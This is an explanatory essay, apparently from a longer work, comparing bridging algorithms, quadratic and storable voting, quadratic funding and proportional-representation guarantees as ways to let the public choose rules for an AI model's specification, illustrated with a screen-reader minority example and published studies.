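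The last column uses a simplified version of the Community Notes formula, without penalties or differences in generosity. It places A at +1 and B at −1. C is at 0 because its members are lukewarm about both S2 and S3, the rules that divide A from B. S5 comes a close second and S4 comes last. C's dislike of S5 is unrelated to the disagreement between A and B, so a single line from A to B barely captures it. The real system also uses a single line, which Selvam and colleagues attribute to practical reasons.

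### A veto without a voice

C's unanimous support for S4 did not contribute to its second place in the three-group version. S4's score of 0.35 is its approval rate in A and B, so the score would stay the same if support in C fell from 100 per cent to 35. S4 made the list because each of the other three candidates was strongly disliked by at least one group.

Suppose somebody adds S6, a rule that the model should greet users politely, and 40 per cent of each group approves. S6 would score 0.40 and push S4 off the list, even though S6 has fewer supporters (400 against 415) and nobody depends on it. If only 5 per cent of A and B had approved of S4, it would have tied with S5 for last place despite unanimous support in C.

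Bridging therefore gives a recognised group something close to a veto. It helps the group block rules it rejects, but not obtain rules that only its own members want. Hafid and colleagues' comparison of selection methods is consistent with this. Bridging usually produced more participants who approved of none of the selected opinions than methods designed to guarantee representation did.

Keeping S5 out still matters a lot to people who can't read the answers it produces. But every recognised group has the same power to block statements, whatever its reasons, so group A could just as easily block a rule that protects group C. Fewer statements also survive as the number of groups grows. If each group had an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a given statement, 81 per cent of statements would get past two groups, 35 per cent past ten, and 12 per cent past twenty.

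Groups that disagree about most things can also agree on something unjust. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that some people on the political left and right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a statement expressing that prejudice could bridge the two sides. The merged version of the example is a milder case. S5 scores 0.69 and looks like common ground between opponents, but it mainly burdens people whom the calculation counts as part of one side. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that bridging may need additional constraints. For a model specification, one constraint could be to reject any rule that violates a minority's basic rights, however much cross-group approval it has.

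### How to find the groups

#### From votes

Polis finds groups from votes alone. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the points into a chosen number of groups around central positions. The software tries two to five groups and picks the number that fits best, with some smoothing to limit how much that number fluctuates as new votes arrive.

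In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations, nearly all with more than 100 participants. Polis had reported only two groups in three-quarters of the conversations for which the number was available. Recalculating from the final votes gave the same number of groups in just 70 of 112 conversations, and more groups in 33 of the other 42. Polis starts each update from the previous result, so its groups depend partly on how the conversation developed, and Gelauff could not reproduce them from the published data. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better. But in the example, changing from two groups to three replaced S5 with S4, so a developer could end up with a different rule for reasons that have little to do with what people think.

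A small group is especially hard to find this way because many of its members never vote on the statements that would distinguish them. Suppose three of the 275 statements in Anthropic's experiment had been about screen readers. If Polis had shown statements at random, about 67 per cent of people who cast the average 34 votes would have seen none of the three. The votes of most members of C would then look like those of other participants with similar opinions about everything else.

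Some people don't fit any of the groups the software finds. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, criticises Polis's method because it can place people in a group whose centre is far from their own views, and points to research on "fair clustering" as an alternative. Better clustering could help people with unusual voting records, but not those members of C who had no chance to vote on anything that set them apart.

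#### From what people say about themselves

Asking participants about themselves is a more reliable way to find C, as long as the organisers think to ask about screen readers. Hafid and colleagues point out that this approach requires sensitive personal information and that the results depend on the quality of that information. Participants may not want to disclose a disability, and some might claim one to gain influence.

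Sorting people into declared groups also misses disagreements that don't follow any label. Blind users who listen to answers may want short sentences, while those who read braille may care more about layout. A single approval rate for "screen-reader users" would hide this difference. A novel view has no label, since the people who would eventually agree with it may have nothing else in common.

Organisers also need to decide which group labels count. Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish deep political divides from harmless differences, such as those between librarians and people who like fishing. As with extra weights, organisers should decide this before anybody votes and explain why the rules might affect each group differently.

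Small groups also produce unreliable scores. In the example, 70 per cent of C approves of S1. If only ten randomly chosen members of C vote on it, there is a 15 per cent chance that five or fewer will approve, and a rule that the group likes could be rejected as a result.

A sensible compromise is to let the software find groups from the votes, then have the organisers check how the groups they named in advance voted on the statements it selects. In the example, the software might merge C into B and select S5. The organisers would then see that only 5 per cent of screen-reader users approve of S5, and could send it back for discussion with that figure attached, without giving every named group an automatic veto.

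### Whether bridging produces bland rules

A common worry about bridging is that it rewards content nobody could object to. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that on social media it might promote cat memes, which people across the political spectrum enjoy. In a model specification, the equivalent would be a list of platitudes.

The constitution that came out of Anthropic's experiment contains several vague instructions, such as to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that "is most acceptable" and the one that "is most worthwhile". These are little help in deciding between two answers. Other instructions are specific. One is to prefer responses that don't fall for tricks, such as a user's claim that the model is in training mode, and another is to prefer responses that ask for clarification when a question is unclear. Anthropic's own constitution, which had not gone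 through any public vote, was also vague in places. For example, it referred to what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say.

The statements that the organisers supplied are more informative. Huang and colleagues started the process with 21 statements and marked eight of them as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear match in the final constitution. The other seven covered free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustices, non-Western perspectives, support for democracy and, in two opposing statements, individual liberty and the common good. Of the 13 statements not marked as controversial, ten have a match.

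This suggests that the process filtered out controversy much more than detail. Bridging may not explain every loss, because some of the controversial statements might also have failed an ordinary majority vote. There was also little disagreement to bridge, since the gap between the share of votes that agreed and the share that disagreed was about 75 percentage points for the typical statement. But if a specification omits controversial subjects, the model still has to respond to them, and the developer's other training determines how.

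Even a rule that seems harmless can leave some people worse off. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution started writing one. Huang and colleagues point to a public principle that favours the response that is "least scary". Many people would approve of that principle without thinking about horror fans, who are probably a minority and lose something they enjoy. The public constitution did not make the model more cautious on every topic, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landings were real, while the other model declined to take a view.

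Organisers can make platitudes less likely to rank highly by ranking only statements that answer the same question. If they ask what a model should do when a user can't see images, "be friendly" is unlikely to outrank S4. Community Notes already has this advantage, because contributors must explain in each note what is misleading about a particular post.

### What Community Notes has achieved

Community Notes provides far more data than any consultation on AI. By January 2025, volunteers had submitted 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Almost 60 per cent of the ratings were "helpful", but far fewer notes reached that status:

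| Status of notes on X, January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 7.9% |
| Needs more ratings | 88.1% |
| Rated not helpful | 4.0% |

The 7.9 per cent covers every note since the system began in 2021, and the rate has varied considerably. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share of notes rated helpful peaked at 13.1 per cent in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2 per cent by May 2025. Laprevotte's newer figures cover 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7 per cent. In late 2025, X introduced an additional scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which may explain some of the recovery. Meta, which has adopted X's algorithm, publishes about 6 per cent of notes.

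Many notes have too few ratings, so these figures don't mean that opposing sides reject nine notes in ten. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note whose real ratings average 0.6 on the scale of i_n therefore needs 18 of them to pass 0.40, and one whose ratings average 0.5 needs 36. Among about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main algorithm's other conditions, Laprevotte found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Such caution protects against flukes and easy manipulation, but it also disadvantages anything that few people have seen.

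The notes that appear seem to be good. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. However, the average published note appears 26 hours after the post, when most people who will ever see the post have seen it. Truong and colleagues find only weak consensus that notes reduce engagement with misinformation, especially early on or when an influential user posted it. They also cite a study of misleading posts that had accurate notes, which found that X never showed the notes on 74 per cent of the posts.

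All this concerns factual corrections, where a link to a good source can persuade people on both sides. A rule about how a chatbot should discuss abortion has no equivalent source, so opposing groups may find it harder to agree on, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the rule is right.

Truong and colleagues simulated what happens when opinions are more divided. They ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters, with each note's true helpfulness known in advance. Even when all the raters were honest, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it published were unhelpful. These percentages depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they aren't estimates of X's actual error rate, but they are a reason to be careful about using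 the algorithm on divisive subjects.

The algorithm did much better in a simpler test, missing only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. That test had 2,000 notes, 2,000 raters and no polarisation, and every rater rated every note. In the larger simulations, the algorithm made fewer errors when people tended to rate notes from the opposite side, and more when they tended to rate notes from their own side.

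X lets volunteers choose what to rate, but the organisers of a public consultation can assign statements to participants. Collecting ten votes from each of three groups on each of 275 statements would take 8,250 votes, less than a quarter of those cast in Anthropic's experiment. The 100 members of group C would each have to cast 27 or 28 votes, fewer than the average participant in that experiment. Ten votes are too few to distinguish reliably between 70 and 50 per cent approval, but they would almost certainly be enough to detect a rejection as strong as group C's rejection of S5.

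## Letting people spend votes on what matters most to them

Quadratic voting lets people show how much a proposal matters to them, which an ordinary ballot can't do. In the 1,000-person example, the 95 screen-reader users in group C who reject S5, the rule on images and rich layout, could each cast several votes against it. Each participant has a budget of credits, and casting v votes for or against a proposal uses v² credits. One vote uses 1 credit, two use 4, three use 9 and ten use 100.

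### Why the price has to rise

The first vote costs 1, the second 3, the third 5 and the tenth 19. A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them.

Suppose people buy votes with dollars and each vote raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point. Someone who would gain $800 from winning values each vote at $8. They buy four votes, because the fourth costs $7 and a fifth would cost $9. Someone who would gain $1,600 values each vote at $16 and buys eight, because the eighth costs $15 and a ninth would cost $17. A person with twice as much to gain buys twice as many votes, so each side's vote total is proportional to the total amount its voters would gain from winning.

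With other prices, the number of votes people buy is no longer proportional to their stake. At a flat $10 per vote, the first person would buy none and the second would buy as many as they could afford. If v votes cost v³, someone would need about four times the stake to buy twice as many votes.

In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) turned this reasoning into a theorem about a group choosing between two options. They assume that each person knows their own stake but only the distribution of other people's, and buys the number of votes that serves them best given how everyone else behaves. They prove that as the group grows, the expected loss from choosing the option with the smaller total value shrinks towards zero.

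The proof is harder than the dollar example suggests, because a vote's chance of changing the result isn't the same for everybody. When one side has a clear overall advantage, a rare extremist on the other side could, in theory, care enough to buy the votes needed to overturn the result alone. The probability that a group contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size, so these upsets hardly matter in a large group. Everyone else buys votes approximately in proportion to their stake.

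The theorem also needs people's stakes to be independent of one another. A news story that made thousands of participants care about the same rule would violate that assumption. Participants have to act separately, and *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) points out that each must use only one account. The theorem measures stakes by what people will pay, which makes sense only if a dollar means the same to everyone.

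### Money and credits

A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose it matters ten times as much. If everyone cares equally about a decision, a rich person will pay ten times as much per vote and buy ten times as many, so 30 rich people would beat 70 poor people by 300 votes to 70. The distortion cancels out if rich and poor people split the same way on the question, but giving each person one vote can produce the better result if they split by wealth.

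*Voting Squared* (2015), a law review article, proposes quadratic voting for politics and argues that the system should improve equity. But even if the results were good, poorer participants would have less opportunity to influence them if votes cost money, and could reasonably object to that. A developer can avoid both problems by giving everyone the same number of artificial credits.

Credits change what the votes measure, though, because they are worthless outside the ballot and spending them on one question leaves fewer for the others. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) sets out a simple model in which, if every vote has the same chance of mattering, a person's votes on each question are proportional to how much they value it compared with the other questions on the ballot. With 100 credits, someone who values two questions at 8 and 6 casts eight votes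 on the first and six on the second, using 64 and 36 credits. Someone who values them at 80 and 60 casts the same votes, despite having ten times as much at stake.

Giving everyone equal credits therefore shows each person's priorities, but not whether one person has more at stake than another. Casella and Sanchez note that the result can still be efficient if people's overall stakes are similar, which is more plausible on a ballot with many questions. With only one question, nobody has a reason to save credits, so every participant casts ten votes and S5 passes by 8,150 to 1,850, the same proportions as before.

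Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, they argue that results from the money version should carry over to credits in a large enough society, because each person would spend very little money anyway. But people who spend little in the money version can use the rest elsewhere, while leftover credits have no use outside the vote. Georgescu and colleagues also prove that quadratic voting prevents a majority from automatically getting its first choice, and that when several options compete, a voter can sometimes do better by giving another option more votes than their favourite.

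### Whether group C can block S5

Suppose the developer puts S5 to a yes-or-no vote on a ballot with many other rules, and everyone has 100 credits for the whole ballot. Of the 185 people who oppose S5, 95 are in group C and 90 are in groups A and B. The table shows how the result depends on how many credits people spend on S5, assuming they can cast fractions of a vote.

| Spending on S5 | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
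|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 815 | 185 | Passes |
| The 95 spend 100 credits each, everyone else spends 1 | 815 | 1,040 | Fails |
| The 95 spend 50 credits each, everyone else spends 1 | 815 | 762 | Passes |
| The 95 spend 100 credits each, everyone else spends 10 | 2,577 | 1,235 | Passes |

In the second row, C's 95 opponents cast ten votes each, or 950, and the other 90 opponents add 90 votes, for a total of 1,040. The 95 would need about 7.63 votes each to break even ((815 − 90)/95), which takes about 58 credits per person.

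The outcome in the third row could easily happen, because C also wants S4, the plain-text rule. If the 95 divide their credits equally between the two rules, they no longer block S5. They could win both votes if each of them cast eight votes against S5 and three for S4, using 64 + 9 = 73 credits, as long as everyone else spent one credit on each rule. But they would have to know roughly how everyone else planned to vote.

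C's success also depends on the other participants hardly caring about S5. If 226 of S5's 815 supporters each spent four credits on it instead of one, they would add 226 votes and S5 would pass by 1,041 to 1,040. In the last row, everyone outside the 95 spreads their credits evenly over ten questions. C could then block S5 only if the ballot had at least 59 questions.

Quadratic voting doesn't help a minority that is only mildly affected. If all 185 opponents spend one credit each, the result is 815 to 185 again. It doesn't help people with scattered concerns much either. If the 95 each cared intensely about a different rule, each rule would get ten votes from its one supporter, against up to 999 from everyone else. Nor does it help novel views, because people don't spend credits on a problem they haven't heard of.

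### Storable and cumulative votes

Cumulative voting gives each person a fixed number of points to divide between questions, and every point counts as a full vote. Storable voting gives people ordinary votes plus bonus votes to use on the questions they care about most. Casella and Sanchez use a simple version with one vote per question and a single bonus vote for the whole ballot.

These rules differ mainly in how much influence one person can concentrate on one question. The last column shows how many of 1,000 participants must spend their whole voting budget on a question to outvote all the others, if the others cast one vote each.

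| Rule | Most votes one person can cast on a question | Smallest group that can win |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 501 |
| Storable votes, one bonus | 2 | 334 |
| Quadratic voting, 100 credits | 10 | 91 |
| Cumulative voting, 100 points | 100 | 10 |

Under cumulative voting, each member of C could help block S5 by spending about eight points, instead of the 58 credits needed under quadratic voting. But any ten determined people could also impose a rule that 990 others mildly dislike. If each person had one bonus vote instead, C would lose by 815 to 280. Quadratic voting lies between these extremes, but the size of the budget matters as much as the formula. With 25 credits, nobody could cast more than five votes on a question, so C could not block S5.

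Storable votes are easy to explain, and even a single bonus vote can improve on majority voting. Casella and Sanchez summarise a theoretical result for large groups. If there are four questions and people's stakes in each are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average stake is 0.5, while the average of each person's highest stake is 0.8. One bonus vote then increases majority voting's advantage over a coin toss by 12 per cent, because (4 × 0.5 + 0.8)/(5 × 0.5) = 1.12. However, this result assumes that neither side of a question cares more than the other on average, which isn't true of S5.

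People don't need to use their votes perfectly to get such gains. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that laboratory participants cast more votes when they cared more, though not in the exact numbers that are optimal in theory. The groups still did almost as well as the theory predicted.

### What people do with a budget

Ordinary opinion surveys let people report strong feelings about every issue without giving anything up. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared quadratic voting with a standard seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". They randomly assigned American voters to use the scale, quadratic voting, or the scale followed by quadratic voting. All participants considered the same ten policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for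 gun buyers. Those using quadratic voting had 100 credits to spend on votes.

The credit budget in quadratic voting made people revise their answers more. They changed their votes about five times on average, compared with once on the scale, and took 132 seconds instead of 102. Among people who used both methods, 13.1 per cent gave strong answers on at least eight of the ten issues when using the scale, but only 7.2 per cent did so with credits. Completion rates were nearly the same, at 68 per cent for the scale and 65 per cent for quadratic voting.

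Votes also helped to distinguish strong opinions from very strong ones. At the end, participants could ask for information about taking action on each issue. People who had cast four or more votes for a policy were more likely to ask than people who had cast three, whereas the scale put both groups in the same top category. *I can show what I really like* reports two further randomised experiments, in which quadratic surveys matched people's behaviour better than a standard scale did when participants had enough credits.

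Asking for information doesn't show that someone has a lot at stake, but it is some evidence that the votes reflect more than a passing opinion. However, unexpectedly few people cast zero votes on an issue. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some participants had a few credits left over and used them on questions where they had meant to stay neutral. Such votes could easily hurt C. In the scenario where C blocks S5, all 815 votes in favour come from people spending a single credit, and some of them might have abstained if they could have saved it. Organisers could let people use leftover credits in a later round.

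#### California's ballot propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested whether these rules would change political decisions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was. About half then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified quadratic ballot, on which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2.

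None of the results changed. The closest was immigration, where the quadratic count was 124.6 to 124.4 and the ordinary count was 136 to 130. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group's answers and counted the votes again. They did this under four assumptions about how people use their votes, and the table gives averages across the four. "Possible benefit" is 0 per cent if propositions are decided at random and 100 per cent if every proposition goes to the side that gave it more points.

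| | Quadratic sample | Storable sample |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 30% | 35% |
| Possible benefit under majority voting | 94% | 71% |
| Possible benefit under the new rule | 98% | 85% |
| Simulations with a minority victory that lowered total benefit | 31% | 11% |

The percentages in the last row cover only the simulations in which a minority won something. Quadratic voting made the overall result worse in nearly a third of those cases. When Casella and Sanchez combined the two samples to compare the rules directly, the rates were almost equal, at 13 per cent for quadratic voting and 14 per cent for storable votes. But quadratic voting produced minority victories more often, in 34 per cent of simulations compared with 18 per cent for storable votes.

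Part of the problem was that too many people in the quadratic group put everything on one proposition. Forty per cent did so, although their own points implied that only 24 per cent should have. Casella and Sanchez found that adding one ordinary vote for each proposition improved the quadratic results. A developer could do the same by giving every participant one free vote on each rule and a smaller budget of credits for extra votes.

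These gains also depend on how well the points measure benefit. Everyone had 100 points, so a person whose family faced deportation could register no more total concern than someone who cared little about any of the four propositions. The test shows that the rules respond to people's priorities, but not that they protect the people with the most to lose.

#### Colorado's legislators

Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritise. They had to decide, for example, whether tackling the opioid crisis was more important than cutting the cost of health care, according to The Colorado Sun. According to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 lawmakers each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all their tokens on one bill, and many bought single votes on a lot of bills. A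 bill on equal pay for women won by a wide margin.

RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* reports that the poll gave the party's leaders a clear ranking after weeks of inconclusive discussion. But RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting and helped run the poll, and a clear ranking isn't necessarily a good one. The top bill also seems to have been widely popular, so its success isn't evidence that the method helped a minority. The poll does show that people with a long ballot spread their votes thinly, which C depends on.

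In 2023, a conservative think tank prepared to challenge the legislature's use of the method in court, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023). A Denver court ruled the system illegal in January 2024, and Democrats replaced it that April, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*. The ruling was about how legislators may vote, so it doesn't stop a company from using the method to consult the public.

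#### Whether people find it usable

Participants in Quarfoot and colleagues' experiment watched a 90-second introduction before voting. They rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, slightly below the 8.5 for the ordinary scale, and some complained that the budget kept them from saying how they really felt. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, about a pilot on local spending in Harlem, identifies access to and understanding of the voting process as the most important factors.

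Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, built both cumulative and quadratic ballots for a public budgeting website but tested only the cumulative one. Twenty-seven students compared it with ranking the options. Three-quarters preferred the cumulative ballot, and they rated how well it let them express their preferences at 7.6 out of 10, against 6.1 for ranking. Wellings and colleagues call that difference significant but report a p-value of 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. When asked in general terms, the students leaned towards simple methods over complex but more accurate ones. Their answers provide little guidance on quadratic voting, where people also have to understand why the second vote takes three credits when the first takes one. For C, the ballot would have to work with a screen reader, including the display of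 remaining credits.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses a related formula to divide money between projects. People donate to projects they like, and a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donations of $1 produce (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while a single donation of $100 produces $100. A sponsor pays the difference between a project's donations and its total funding.

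Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, has used the method since 2018 to support open-source software and other public goods. Its sponsors provide a fixed sum for each round, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, so the platform scales down the subsidies to fit. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight people who helped manage these rounds. Six said the formula disproportionately rewarded the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had too little time to read every description and tended to support projects they already knew.

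This is almost the opposite of what C needs. Ten people have to give $100 each, or $1,000 in total, to produce the same $10,000 for their project as a hundred people who give $100 in total. Miller and colleagues show that the problem gets worse when people donate out of sympathy for others. Suppose one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one, but that person has many friends who donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the entire subsidy goes to the second project.

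Weyl, who helped develop quadratic voting and quadratic funding, worked with Miller and Kanich on a replacement for quadratic funding that accounts for connections between donors. Gitcoin has used the replacement in 89 per cent of its funding rounds since its introduction. A developer could still use quadratic funding to decide which accessibility tools to pay for, but should expect well-connected groups to do better than isolated ones.

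### Inclusive.AI

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) tried quadratic voting on a question about AI behaviour in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. On a platform called Inclusive.AI, 114 people in the United States considered how a language model should describe a video of a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed the model's existing description with a chatbot and then with one another, before dividing tokens among four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

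The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four voting systems. Half used quadratic voting and half used weighted voting, where each token counts as a full vote, as in cumulative voting. Within each half, either everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of them.

| | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, 20/80 | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, 20/80 |
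|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| More specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| User feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Average rating of the process (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.93 |

The percentages are the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option. The options came in the same order in all four groups, with more specific facts first, so the experiment provides no example of quadratic voting changing which option people favoured most. Sharma and colleagues also did not test whether a minority with a strong preference did better under one system than another.

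They mainly measured what participants thought of the process. They favour quadratic voting with equal tokens, but that combination received the lowest average rating, and quadratic voting with very unequal tokens received the highest. However, their regressions show statistically significant benefits of 0.48 points from quadratic voting and 0.40 from equal tokens. Those results can't come from the ratings in the table, where quadratic voting has an average advantage of less than 0.1 and equal tokens do slightly worse. The regressions probably use answers to a separate question about whether the distribution of votes could lead to unexpected outcomes. Participants may well have found quadratic voting with equal tokens more predictable without being more satisfied with it overall.

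With fewer than 31 people in each group and dozens of survey questions, some differences would also appear by chance. The clearest result is that people with equal tokens saw the process as more politically equal, which supports equal budgets under any voting rule. Sharma and colleagues also claim that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. No group in the experiment used one person, one vote, so they have no evidence for this.

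### What a spent credit can justify

Giving everyone equal credits answers the objection about wealth, but some philosophers object to treating votes as something to trade at all. *Impartiality and democracy* extends the debate about buying and selling votes to quadratic and storable voting, whose credits work like money in some respects. Credits encourage people to give up influence on questions where they have a considered opinion to gain more on questions they care more about. Anyone who thinks voters owe one another an impartial judgement on each question has reason to object to this trade.

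The objection is weaker for S5, where votes are mainly claims, than for a rule about assisted death, where they are also judgments. Members of A and B lose little if they save their credits for something other than S5. But on assisted death, ten votes from someone with strong convictions are no better evidence than one vote from someone who has thought carefully and remains uncertain.

Spending credits also doesn't show why someone cares. A participant who wants the model to mock a religion can spend 100 credits on that as easily as a blind participant can spend them on readable answers. Credits can also favour the person with less at stake, because a participant with one minor complaint and no other interests can cast ten votes on it, while a disabled participant with five serious problems has to divide the same budget among them.

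For these reasons, credits are more useful for finding minorities with strong views than for deciding what they should get. If 95 participants put all their credits against S5, the organisers can see this in the data even if S5 passes by 2,577 to 1,235. They can then ask those participants why, check whether the rule affects them more than others, and hold a second vote once everyone has heard the answer.

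## Guaranteeing minorities a share of the rules

Choosing the statements with the most approvals can leave almost half the participants with none they support. If 51 per cent approve of one set of ten statements, 49 per cent approve of a different ten, and the developer keeps ten, all ten will come from the majority's set. Extra votes or credits might correct this, but somebody has to decide how much extra weight or credit to give. The main alternative keeps every vote equal and guarantees each group influence in proportion to its size.

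### One place for every n/k people

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines such a guarantee for elections in which people approve as many candidates as they like, and it works the same way for statements. If n people choose a list of k statements, each place on the list corresponds to n/k people. The list provides justified representation if every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement includes at least one person who approves of something on the list.

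In the 1,000-person example, the quota for a list of two statements is 1,000/2 = 500. Group C, the 100 screen-reader users, is too small to have a claim, and so are the 415 people who approve of S4, the plain-text rule. If participants had submitted more statements and the developer had kept ten, the quota would be 100 and C would qualify. But S1, the rule about saying when unsure, would already satisfy C's claim, because the guarantee requires only one member of C to approve of it and 70 do.

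People in A and B who approve of S4 don't help much. If approvals of different statements are independent within each group, only about 33 supporters of S4 approve of neither S1 nor S5, the rule on images and rich layout. Once S1 and S5 are chosen, these remaining supporters could claim a place only if the list had at least 31 places.

A simple procedure always meets the guarantee. The organisers pick the statement with the most approvals, set aside everyone who approves of it, and repeat with the people who remain. To see why this works, suppose that after k rounds some group of n/k people all approved of the same statement but of none of the chosen ones. Their statement had at least n/k supporters in every round, so each chosen statement had at least as many. The k rounds would then have set aside all n people, including this group, which is a contradiction.

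Checking a list that someone else has chosen is just as easy. For each statement left out, the organisers count its supporters who approve of nothing on the list. If any count reaches n/k, the list fails. This test covers every possible group and needs no information about anyone's disability or politics, whereas bridging protected C only when the organisers recognised it as a group.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* applies the guarantee to comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on other people's. For each of ten questions, the researchers chose eight comments with and without it:

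| How comments were ranked | Lists that already met the guarantee | People who approved of nothing, without it | With it | Approximate loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| Bridging across political groups | 50% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Software that rates the text for respect, reasoning and similar qualities | 100% | 4% | 2% | 15% |

Meeting the guarantee required little sacrifice, partly because one or two comments were always enough, and the researchers could fill the other six or seven places however they liked. The software's perfect record may also be misleading. Remesh participants vote on only a few comments, so their other votes had to be predicted. The researchers suspect that those predictions favour the longer comments that the software also rates highly.

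The guarantee would probably have changed nothing in Anthropic's 2023 experiment. With 1,002 participants and 95 ideas, it would have covered any 11 people who approved of the same statement. But the chosen statements were so popular that nearly everyone must have approved of at least one.

### Ratings and equal blocs

A stronger guarantee has to distinguish a rule that people need from one they merely accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed balanced justified representation, which uses ratings instead of approvals. It also divides the participants into k blocs of equal size and assigns each bloc to one statement on the list. The list fails if, however the organisers draw the blocs, there is a group the size of one bloc whose members all rate another statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

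The ratings matter for C. Suppose its 100 members all rate S4 at 6 out of 6, S1 at 3 and nothing else above 5. If a ten-place list omits S4, every member of C gets a statement they rate below 6, although they all rate S4 at 6. The list therefore fails, and the developer has to include S4.

The equal blocs limit how much of the list a small group can take. A follow-up paper, also called *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side satisfies the original guarantee, but makes a 10 per cent view look as common as a 90 per cent view. The balanced version gives the nine people nine-tenths of the list. C would likewise get one place in ten, and the other groups could object if it got five.

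Aziz and colleagues protect large groups differently, through a requirement called extended justified representation. A group twice the quota that agrees on two statements must include someone who approves of two chosen statements, a group three times the quota that agrees on three must include someone who approves of three, and so on. Fish and colleagues object that adding up people's satisfaction in this way can favour vague statements. Suppose two people are choosing two statements. Each has a favourite that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two vague statements at 2. The vague pair gives each person a total of 4, while the two favourites give each person 3, so the extended version requires the vague pair. The balanced version requires the favourites, because it depends on how well a single statement represents each person.

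That is a sensible way to summarise public opinion, since a summary can include contradictory statements. It is less suitable for a model specification, whose rules apply to everyone. S4 and S5 are compatible, but a model can't follow both a rule to help plan an assisted death and a rule to refuse. The developer can use a proportional list to see which positions have enough support to need an answer, but still has to resolve the conflicts between them.

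The guarantee also depends on the length of the list. Cutting it from ten statements to nine raises the quota from 100 to 112, and C loses its claim unless at least 12 people in A or B rate S4 as highly as C does. The developer should therefore fix the length before anyone votes. The developer also needs a separate check for harm, since the quota only measures how many people support a statement. None of these guarantees covers a novel view that only three people hold.

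### When a language model writes the candidates

A group can claim a statement only if somebody has written it. Fish and colleagues address this by having a language model write new statements, an approach they call generative social choice. The model also predicts how each participant would rate a statement, based on what they wrote in a survey. Each round looks for the statement and group of n/k people that make the lowest rating within the group as high as possible, then adds the statement to the list and sets those people aside. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model did both jobs perfectly, the list would satisfy the balanced guarantee against every statement anyone could write.

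The researchers tried this by using GPT-4o to produce five statements from the views of 100 Americans about abortion. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

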